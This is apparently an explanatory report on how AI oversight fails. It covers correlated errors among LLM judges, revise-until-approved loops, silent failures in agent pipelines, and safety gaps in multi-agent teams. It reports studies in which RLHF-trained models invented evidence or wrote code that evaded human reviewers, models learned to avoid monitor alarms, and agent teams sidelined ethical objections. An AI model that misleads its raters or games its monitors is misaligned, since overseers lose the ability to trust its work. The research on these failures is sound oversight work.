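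A judge that works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches will approve a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the four-option questions that the first model got wrong. If it chose among the wrong options at random, it would approve about 17% of the first model's errors. If it picks the same wrong option as the first model 60% of the time when both are wrong, it approves 30%.

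Kim and colleagues had leaderboard models grade one another, treating the judge's own answers as correct. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces shared mistakes only modestly. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. Models with different brand names can also be closely related. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

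More accurate models were more likely to share their remaining mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Similarity is therefore

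κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

In this simple version, two such models that agree on 91% of questions have a κ of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

In one experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explained some of this, but after controlling for it, the correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

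One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. If the two models' written answers were no more accurate than their multiple-choice answers, the judge accepted at least 50% of the smaller Qwen model's errors and at least 32% of Llama's.

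These correlations do not prove that similarity causes lenient judging. Goel and colleagues point out that a proper test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Models can also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that at least 36 of the 37 models it compared gave the same "wrong" answer on seven questions, six of which had a faulty key or more than one correct option. Such cases are too rare to explain a 60% agreement rate, but they probably account for a disproportionate share of the errors that all models seem to make.

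### Panels of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, so the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of 100 would be equivalent to only 2.5.

The joint errors are more worrying. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. About half of these mistaken verdicts wrongly labelled something a contradiction, so the judges seem to share a bias. Some of the 51 may again be mistakes in the reference labels.

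A panel can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help. That is true if a firm knows which model is best, but for a firm that doesn't, the relevant comparison is between the vote and a typical member.

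The paper also finds that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and treats this as a sign that the group as a whole knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because if the questions had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

A different kind of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The vendor of one decision model warned that it might read negations and limits on scope too literally. LLM judges repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors, even when the researchers told them to watch for negations and limits on scope. But people had disagreed about some of these items, so the graders may have shared a defensible reading that differed from the reference labels.

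Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, describes a small pilot that shows how much the results depend on the voting rule. AI reviewers examined 100 short programs with a planted bug and 100 without. One panel had three Anthropic models of different sizes. Another combined the smallest of these with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, from two other companies. A third ran the smallest Anthropic model three times at a setting that made its answers identical, so it had only one effective vote.

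| Panel | Flags needed | Bugs caught | Clean programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model three times | Any number | 98% | 51% |
| Three models, one company | All three | 88% | 10% |
| Three models, one company | Two | 98% | 27% |
| Three models, one company | One | 99% | 54% |
| Three models, three companies | All three | 83% | 25% |
| Three models, three companies | Two | 98% | 47% |
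| Three models, three companies | One | 100% | 79% |

Under every voting rule, the panel from three companies raised more false alarms than the panel from one company. This probably reflects the ability of the individual models more than diversity, since the single-company panel included two larger models. The false-alarm rates are also too high, because some of the programs counted as clean had real defects that their tests had missed. The first panel of different models is the most useful comparison for a firm choosing a voting rule. Requiring all three models to flag a program, rather than any two, would let through 12 bugs instead of two but raise 17 fewer false alarms.

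A second review by the same model can be worthwhile if the model's answers vary from run to run. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that 52.2% of the distinct findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both. If each review made the same number of findings, the second would add about 31% to the first review's total. Some findings may be false alarms, so the gain in detected errors could be smaller.

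Giving an AI judge better evidence may help more than using a stronger model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges from three tiers of model with and without the source document. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors caught and the share of right answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%. Without the source, the highest score was 58.7%, and stronger models did hardly better than weaker ones. The lowest score with the source was 77.5%. A judge without the source has to rely on what it learned in training, which may include the same misconception that misled the model it is checking.

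Evidence can also mislead both models. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program in which an outdated comment suggests that a function deletes an entry, when it only removes the entry from an index. A model relied on the comment and wrote a false explanation of a security flaw, and a judge that read the same code accepted the explanation.

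### Revision until approval

When a model revises a draft until it passes the judge, the model fixes the errors that the judge can detect and leaves the others. Suppose the firm's AI writes 100 drafts, of which 70 are correct, 20 have errors that the judge can detect, and 10 have errors that it cannot. In the best case, the model fixes all 20 detectable errors. In a worse case, a quarter of those fixes introduce a new error that the judge cannot detect.

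| | Wrong drafts | Errors the judge reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 30 | 20 |
| After perfect repairs | 10 | 0 |
| After repairs that add five hidden errors | 15 | 0 |

In both cases, the final drafts are much better than the originals. But the judge no longer reports any errors, so its reports can't show how many remain or whether the repairs caused new ones. Any loop like this ends with a 100% approval rate, because it stops only when the judge approves everything.

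Whether the loop reduces escaped errors depends on what the firm would otherwise do with rejected drafts. If it would have sent all 100 drafts to clients, the loop cuts wrong reports from 30 to 10 or 15. If a competent person would have corrected the 20 rejected drafts, only the ten hidden errors would have escaped. In the worse case, replacing that person with the loop raises escaped errors to 15, even though the log looks perfect.

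False alarms can do further damage because the model then revises drafts that were already right. In the experiments on security reports, one rubric led judges to fail 94% of correct reports. At that rate, the model would needlessly revise about 66 of the firm's 70 correct drafts. If it spoiled a quarter of those too, about 31 drafts would be wrong at the end, one more than before the loop started.

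Models may also change a correct answer just because someone asks them to reconsider. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models treat a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong. The paper suggests that training on human ratings causes this, since people rarely question an answer they like, but it did not examine the models' internal workings. It proposes training models to keep an answer when they have good reason to be confident in it.

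The loop can also let an error through when the judge's verdicts are partly random. Suppose the model rewords a wrong draft without fixing the error, and the judge has an independent 70% chance of catching that error each time. The chance that the judge approves the draft within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Limiting the number of attempts before a person takes over would prevent some of these errors from getting through.

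### Training on human approval

The same kind of pressure can arise during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts their ratings. If people sometimes approve convincing mistakes, this training can make such mistakes more common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The question-answering model was trained in two separate versions, one using ratings for that task and the other using general chatbot ratings.

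| | Change in human approval | Change in wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained question-answering model selected or invented evidence to defend wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Wen and colleagues rewarded it during training for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because the reviewers tended to write only a few simple tests themselves.

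The reviewers also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the share of correct programs stayed exactly the same, the published figures for programming imply that people accepted more wrong programs but about as many right ones as before. By contrast, the AI judges in the experiment with plausible explanations became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment therefore shows that people can approve more of a model's outputs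 without the model becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human ratings makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken views when answers that do so are overrepresented among the model's highest-rated outputs. The paper identifies a bias in raters' choices that predicts when this will happen, and a developer could look for that bias before training begins. A related concern is that a model trained against an AI monitor may learn to avoid the monitor's alarms instead of the behaviour that triggers them.

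### What judges catch when someone plants the errors

Researchers can plant known errors to measure what a judge misses without relying on the judge's own reports. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In one example, the abstract gave a 2.5-fold speed increase while the results still gave 2.25. Every error contradicted something else in the paper, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge.

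Two AI reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors on average when asked for an ordinary review. Adding a sentence that told them to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%, but they still missed 78% of the errors.

When a reviewer catches twice as many errors, it is often because the reviewer has become readier to flag anything. That probably explains less of the gain here, because Alharbi counted an error as caught only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. But Alharbi never tested the added instruction on papers without planted errors, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

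Of the two reviewers, Pixtral caught 36% of the contradictory numbers in ordinary reviews without figures, and Qwen caught 1%. Neither caught any case where a paper stated a trend in the wrong direction, such as accuracy falling when the tables showed it rising. A panel of the two would help with numbers but would still miss every reversed trend. Pixtral may have had an advantage because it had proposed the planted errors and later graded the reviews. When Alharbi checked 63 of its grading decisions by hand, 92% were right.

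When the reviewers could see the figures as well as the text, they gave the papers higher scores and caught fewer errors. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the reviewers had never seen. An AI editor then read each pair of reviews and the full paper, wrote an assessment, and made a final decision. It agreed with the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

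Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral are much weaker than current leading models, so their low detection rates may be poor evidence of what a good AI reviewer can do today. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report high detection on a larger benchmark of 1,164 planted contradictions in papers from five conferences. They credit both the underlying model and the design of their review system, which reads the main text and the appendix separately before writing anything. Contradictions closer to a paper's main claims were easier to detect. Some of the planted text may also have been easy to spot because it did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which human raters thought was true of 34% of a sample.

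Hu and colleagues tested judges on the harder task of checking the reasoning behind an AI's verdict on whether code had a security flaw. Their system, VERA, makes the model record its reasoning in a fixed form that lists each variable, each operation on it, and the resulting state. Ordinary software then checks most of the form against the program and looks for contradictions. Flawed reasoning was about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, so checking verdicts alone would not have revealed it.

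In one case, the model recorded on its form that a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) was empty. The next step used the pointer anyway, which can crash a program, yet the model declared the code free of that fault. VERA found the contradiction, but a judge that assessed the reasoning as a whole rated it free of errors.

Hu and colleagues report that this kind of free-form judge missed 86.8% of the records in which VERA's automatic checks found an error. That figure overstates what is known about the judge, because it counts all of VERA's findings as correct. VERA checked completed forms, while the judge read ordinary prose, so some of the contradictions VERA found may be mistakes in filling out a complicated form. The paper's agreement table implies a lower miss rate for whole records, at most 59% to 78% depending on the judge, so the 86.8% may count individual kinds of error.

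Telling the judges to look for eight specific kinds of error in the same prose did not solve the problem. They reported missing steps in 76% to 97% of the explanations, while VERA found them in 26% of the forms. As with the panels, a stricter judge produced more flags, but the number of flags alone could not show whether it was better at finding errors.

The best evidence for VERA comes from forms in which Hu and colleagues planted faults. In one type of fault, a step referred to a path through the program that the form never listed. VERA's code caught every such fault and raised no false alarms. Three LLM judges read the same forms with instructions to look for this fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 68% to 75%, depending on the kind of security flaw, and DeepSeek-V3 caught 42% to 64%. Mistral Large caught at least 99%, but it also reported the fault in 9% to 26% of forms that contained a different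 fault.

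## How errors lose their warning signs between stages

Checks near the end of a pipeline depend on what the earlier stages pass on. When a tool fails, it usually returns an error message, but the message may not reach the checks.

Suppose the report-writing firm's AI looks up a client's transactions before drafting the quarterly report, and the database times out. The harness catches the error and returns an empty list, because its programmer didn't want one failed lookup to stop the whole run. A model summarises the list as showing that the client made no transactions this quarter, and another model puts that claim in the draft. The LLM judge checks the draft against the summary, finds that they agree, and approves the draft. The person who signs off sees no sign of the timeout, and would have to know the client or look up the transactions again to catch the mistake.

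A failure can lose its warning signs in four ways:

| What happens | What the next stage receives |
| --- | --- |
| Suppression: code discards the error | An empty list, or nothing |
| Loss of detail: code passes on a vaguer message | "Data unavailable", with no cause |
| Substitution: code supplies a fallback | Last quarter's transactions |
| Invention: a model fills the gap | A plausible account of this quarter |

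In the example, the harness suppresses the error and the first model then makes up a quiet quarter. A fallback or a made-up result looks like ordinary work, whereas a vague error message would at least have shown that something went wrong, and an empty result may look odd to someone expecting data.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately made agents' tools fail. The agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. If the firm's agents behaved the same way, replacing error messages with plausible values would raise the share of unflagged failures from 9% to 41%.

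Wang and colleagues also searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. People who had earlier labelled the runs blamed a different agent in most of these cases. The collection contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often this happens in general.

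### Silent failures in one working system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which a personal assistant system failed while its automated indicators stayed green. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and analyses. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the running system still follows its design rules.

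Every night, a job has a model pick out important signals from about 290 notes, then has a model look for themes across them. In one incident, a malformed character cut short a request to the first model, and the server returned an error. A logging function printed the error to the same channel as the model's results, so the next program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a finding. The model that looked for themes received a batch of these messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", though there was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

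Every part of the system had worked as designed. Wu added several defences, the most important of which was a tiny change that sent error messages to a separate channel. The model then no longer received the text it had built the story from.

In another incident, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The backup model provider's original message had explained that daytime jobs had used up its free quota. Three pieces of code each shortened that message before it reached the owner, who could tell that something had failed but not why.

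When a third job's call to a model failed, a simple fallback script filtered some lines from the notes and sent the leftover headings as a weekly review. The job also recorded that a model had written the review. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Errors in the governance checks were suppressed too. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks kept theirs in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for those 67 checks and recorded each as a pass. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which passed anyway. Separately, the summary of results counted checks that failed but not those that crashed, so it reported that every rule held.

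The longest incident lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking backups to an external drive, and it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. An empty result could mean either there was nothing to find or the tool lacked permission to check.

Some defences caused new incidents. An automated program added a validation step to eight scripts but left out a line of code that the step needed. The scripts' error handling let them continue when the step crashed, so all eight skipped validation and still passed their tests. Another program, which Wu built to keep the job schedule in line with the official list of jobs, caused three incidents.

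People noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and seeing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. This is a good reason to have someone regularly read what a system produces, but it doesn't show that human readers detect more failures than tests do. Wu recorded an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed green, so the collection excludes failures that the tests stopped in time. If the tests had stopped 200 other failures over the same eight weeks, they would have caught about 90% of the total, and Wu would still have recorded the same 22 incidents.

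The collection also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu owns the system and classified the incidents with the help of Anthropic's Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classifications. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive owner may have raised the share of incidents that people noticed.

Selection affects another of Wu's findings even more. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the governance checks already in place could have prevented them. The checks could have fully prevented none, though they gave partial warning of two. Any incident the checks had prevented could not have entered the collection, so this result doesn't show how often they work. In 12 of the 15, no check had ever covered that kind of failure, so running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped.

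For 13 of the 15 incidents, Wu judged that checks added afterwards would largely block the same kind of failure. Wu was rating the new checks, not counting repeat failures they had stopped. The study also recorded no recurrence whenever Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, although some scans had been running for only a few weeks. Fixing a single instance worked less well. Two days after Wu repaired a missing line in one script, the automated program made the same mistake in the eight scripts that skipped their validation.

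### Silent failures as a share of all failures

Wu's study shows how a pipeline can hide an error, but it doesn't compare the pipeline with a simpler version of the same system. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more designs, with a testing suite built around 12 example multi-agent systems. It examines answer quality in three that worked on the same questions. About 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned an incomplete or factually wrong answer without an obvious sign of trouble. The rest were mostly empty answers, exceptions and timeouts.

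This figure means that an operator who monitors only crashes, timeouts and empty answers would miss most failures in these systems. It doesn't show that adding agents makes failures silent, because Ma and colleagues did not measure the share of silent failures for single models or for the same systems with fewer stages. A single model that gets a question wrong in one step also usually raises no alarm.

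The study also shows that a judge can miss a warning the system produced. In some runs, one agent found the right answer but another kept rejecting it until the run timed out. A judge watching the run could see the timeout, but judges that received only the final response and the correct answer often missed timeouts and exceptions. They could mark such a run as a success because the right answer appeared in the text.

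An improvement can even result in a high share of silent failures. Microsoft's scaffold, for example, eliminated invalid code, so almost all the remaining failures were silent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer example in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, and deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between the agents.

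The study compared three arrangements. In the sequential one, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor assigns a worker the task, then checks the evidence and decides. The flat arrangement adds a second route to the sequential chain, which takes the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent, so it has more structure than the sequential one despite its name.

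The figures below come from matched runs with a fault and complete records of what the agents did.

| Arrangement | Failures per 1,000 runs | Silent failures | Failures with a warning | Silent share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 946 | 176 | 770 | 18.6% |
| Hierarchical | 947 | 171 | 776 | 18.1% |
| Flat | 321 | 166 | 155 | 51.6% |

Adding the second route cut failures with a warning by 80% but silent failures only slightly, so the silent share of failures nearly tripled. That share alone doesn't show that the team with the extra route is much more reliable. When that team does fail, though, an operator is less likely to get a warning.

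How often failures were silent depended on the type of fault. When part of a message went missing but the rest still looked valid, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent. The share was 26.3% for altered content and 10.0% for outdated messages. When the worker's evidence never arrived or arrived too late, none were silent, because the next agent could not continue without it and so the failure was obvious.

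Across all the faults, 20.7% of failures were silent, far below the 75% in MAESTRO. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues chose which faults to introduce, and several of those tend to stop a run. If they had introduced more partial messages and fewer lost ones, a larger share of failures would have been silent.

Some of the silent failures would not have harmed a user who cared only about the answer. In one task on a discussion forum, three required pieces of evidence disappeared from a message and the verifier still accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence.

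### Flat and hierarchical teams

Across all runs with a fault, the flat arrangement succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. However, the test favoured the flat arrangement, because five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the message that carries the worker's evidence, which is the message the second route duplicates.

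When the evidence was lost after the worker had produced it, the flat arrangement succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two. When the original request or a tool's result was lost earlier, before the two routes separated, the difference was less than one point, because a second route can't deliver evidence that the worker never produced.

On the same set of faulted runs, switching to a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. Better models would presumably get more tasks right in the first place, but they can still use only the information that reaches them.

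*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) seems to contradict this result. It found that when some agents were modified to make mistakes, or errors were inserted into their messages, accuracy fell least in hierarchical teams, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones.

The two studies use the same names for different designs. In the 2024 study, the agent at the top of the hierarchy could compare answers from several agents that had worked on the same subtask. The supervisor in the message study had one worker and one copy of the evidence. In both studies, the best arrangement gave the deciding agent another source for information that might be wrong or missing. A firm choosing between designs should trace where each piece of evidence comes from and count the independent routes by which it can reach the decision.

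A second route can still hide a problem in the first. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the flat team completed every run that had a fault, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The other route kept the mistake from affecting the result, as a plant's remaining defences hid the breaches that Rasmussen described. A check on the evidence eliminated these recorded acceptances without reducing the success rate. When Zhou and colleagues extended the fault to both routes, all 18 runs failed.

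### What "17 times more errors" means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplify them 4.4 times. People often cite these figures when arguing about whether teams of agents multiply mistakes. The paper's success rates show that independent agents do not give 17 times as many wrong answers, although many readers will take the first figure to mean that.

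The researchers compared single agents with four types of team on six benchmarks, including financial research, web browsing and software repair. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigned work and reviewed the results. In decentralised teams, agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let agents message each other directly.

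Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's error rate divided by the error rate of a single agent:

task-level factor = (1 − team's success rate)/(1 − single agent's success rate).

The trace-level factor is an estimate of how much extra computation results from coordination failures between agents. The researchers derived it from the tokens, or fragments of text, in each run's logs. The table shows trace-level factors next to task-level factors calculated from average success rates.

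| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks. Even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of error rates. The paper's task-level factors are about 1.1 to 1.3. Factors calculated from the average success rates are slightly lower, perhaps because the researchers averaged the benchmarks differently. By either calculation, independent agents did somewhat worse than a single agent. Based on the averages, the other teams did almost the same as a single agent.

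It is also unclear what the trace-level factor measures. Independent agents have by far the highest value, although they never communicate and the paper's error classification lists no coordination failures for them. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so the factor can't simply measure the length of a run. By itself, it had no detectable relationship with success in the statistical model (p = 0.66). Each arrangement had one value for all six benchmarks, which would make it hard to separate the factor's effect from that of anything else that differs between the arrangements.

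That fixed value hides large differences between tasks. On financial research, centralised teams reduced the error rate from 65.1% to 36.9%, a task-level factor of 0.57. The agents could examine company filings, news and operations in parallel and then combine their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralised teams raised the error rate from 43.2% to 71.8%, a factor of 1.66. One agent would look up a recipe and another would check the inventory before a third did the only necessary work. All the systems had the same total token budget, so these extra steps left fewer tokens for solving the problem.

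Neither factor measures how visible the errors are. A team with a task-level factor of 1 could report all of its failures or none of them. The closest evidence in the paper concerns information lost during a task. Single agents failed to use facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams, whose orchestrator combined the agents' findings. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but misunderstandings and conflicts between their agents caused coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

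## Who acts on a problem in a team of agents

An agent that receives evidence of an error still has to look at it and treat the problem as its own to fix. Suppose the report-writing firm splits its drafting among several agents. One calculates the client's returns after fees, another lists the fees, and a third writes the summary and subtracts the fees a second time. Each agent checks its own part and finds nothing wrong, because the mistake appears only when someone compares the parts.

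The mistake can go uncorrected because no agent checks the whole report, or because the agent writing the summary notices that the figures don't add up but carries on, since returns are another agent's job. Both are forms of diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychologists' research on bystanders in emergencies.

Only the first problem is strictly a loss of detection. In the second, an agent has already found the mistake, so more testing would help little. Suppose 100 reports contain this mistake, and agents check the whole report in 50 cases, notice the mistake in 40 of those, and correct it in 10. If they checked all 100 this way at the same rates, they would correct 20. If they instead corrected every mistake they already notice, they would correct 40. The firm may find it hard to tell which problem it has, because the error log doesn't show whether an agent noticed a mistake and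 said nothing or never looked.

### A manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model. Each team had a manager and eight coders. The manager read the task, divided it into eight parts, and gave one to each coder. They all worked in the same folder but could not message each other.

In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

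No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

Within the budget, a program could treat only 14 patients, or half of the sepsis cases if it chose perfectly.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent, so the team's programs missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis.

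The team may have given more weight to the budget, but that can't be the whole explanation. The best modified version of the team scored 84 points higher than the basic one, and no score can exceed 100%, so the basic team caught at most about 16% of cases on average. Treating 14 patients at random would have caught 14%. By the same reasoning, the single agent caught at most about 75%. It was much safer than the team but still fell far short of the safety goal.

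The gap varied greatly by model and task:

| Model | Sepsis gap (points) | News gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

In the news task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 articles. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a developer could not have predicted either gap from the other or from the model's capability.

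The third kind of task was writing consulting proposals. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), describes one such task for a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. A team of agents running the same model, Opus 4.1, proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. Some agents raised ethical concerns in these consulting tasks, but others ignored their emails or excluded them from later conversations.

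Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the ten consulting scenarios and had an LLM judge score the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. Opus 4.1 again had a clear gap between teams and single agents. With instructions that put business first, Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.81 or 0.95 points lower than a single agent, depending on the team's structure. The other models had smaller gaps.

These averages leave out runs that produced no proposal. Under the business-first instructions, this removed as many as 124 of the 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6. If those agents were refusing unethical requests, the averages understate how much safer the single agent was.

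### Testing, finding and fixing

To find out why teams did worse on the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. For each run, it recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen that it was failing patients, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, the basic team did each of these less often than the single agent. Even among runs where an agent had found harm, the team tried to fix it less often.

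On average across the five models, an agent in the basic team found harm in 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs. These figures include runs in which the program worked well and there was little harm to find, so they are not detection rates.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups disappears after accounting for what the groups did. On the sepsis task, the average gap across all five models shrank as follows:

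| Behaviours accounted for | Remaining gap (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.1 |
| Testing | 18.4 |
| Testing and finding harm | 16.8 |
| Testing, finding harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap, and the remainder is not statistically significant. The largest drop comes in the last row, but that row also reflects differences in testing and discovery, because an agent can fix only what somebody has found. The analysis therefore can't show whether failing to find harm or ignoring harm already found contributed more to the gap.

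It can't show that the behaviours caused the gap either. The researchers assigned runs to single agents or teams at random, so the arrangement did cause the gap, but they did not assign testing or fixing. Sonnet also knew each program's final score before it labelled the run. It was told to quote the transcript for every behaviour it recorded, but it may still have looked harder for signs of care in runs that ended well.

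In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance. No agent in a basic Mythos Preview team found harm in any run, yet those teams scored only three points below the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well but the news results only weakly.

### Which changes to the team worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, including adding reviewers. In one version each coder had a separate reviewer, in another the coders reviewed each other's work, and in a third the manager reviewed everything. A coder could not finish a part until the reviewer approved it. The researchers also ran all three versions with reviewers told to test how each part affected the safety of the whole system. None of these six arrangements reliably brought the team up to the level of a single agent.

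Giving coders safety duties didn't reliably close the gap either. In one version, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and had instructions to fix any problem they saw, whoever had caused it. In another, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.

A safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file. The researchers also tested a group chat and a safety document that the manager wrote for the whole team before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's score on the sepsis task, with the single agent for comparison.

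| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 59 | 36 | 35 | 1 | 5 |
| Group chat | 54 | 16 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety document | 54 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
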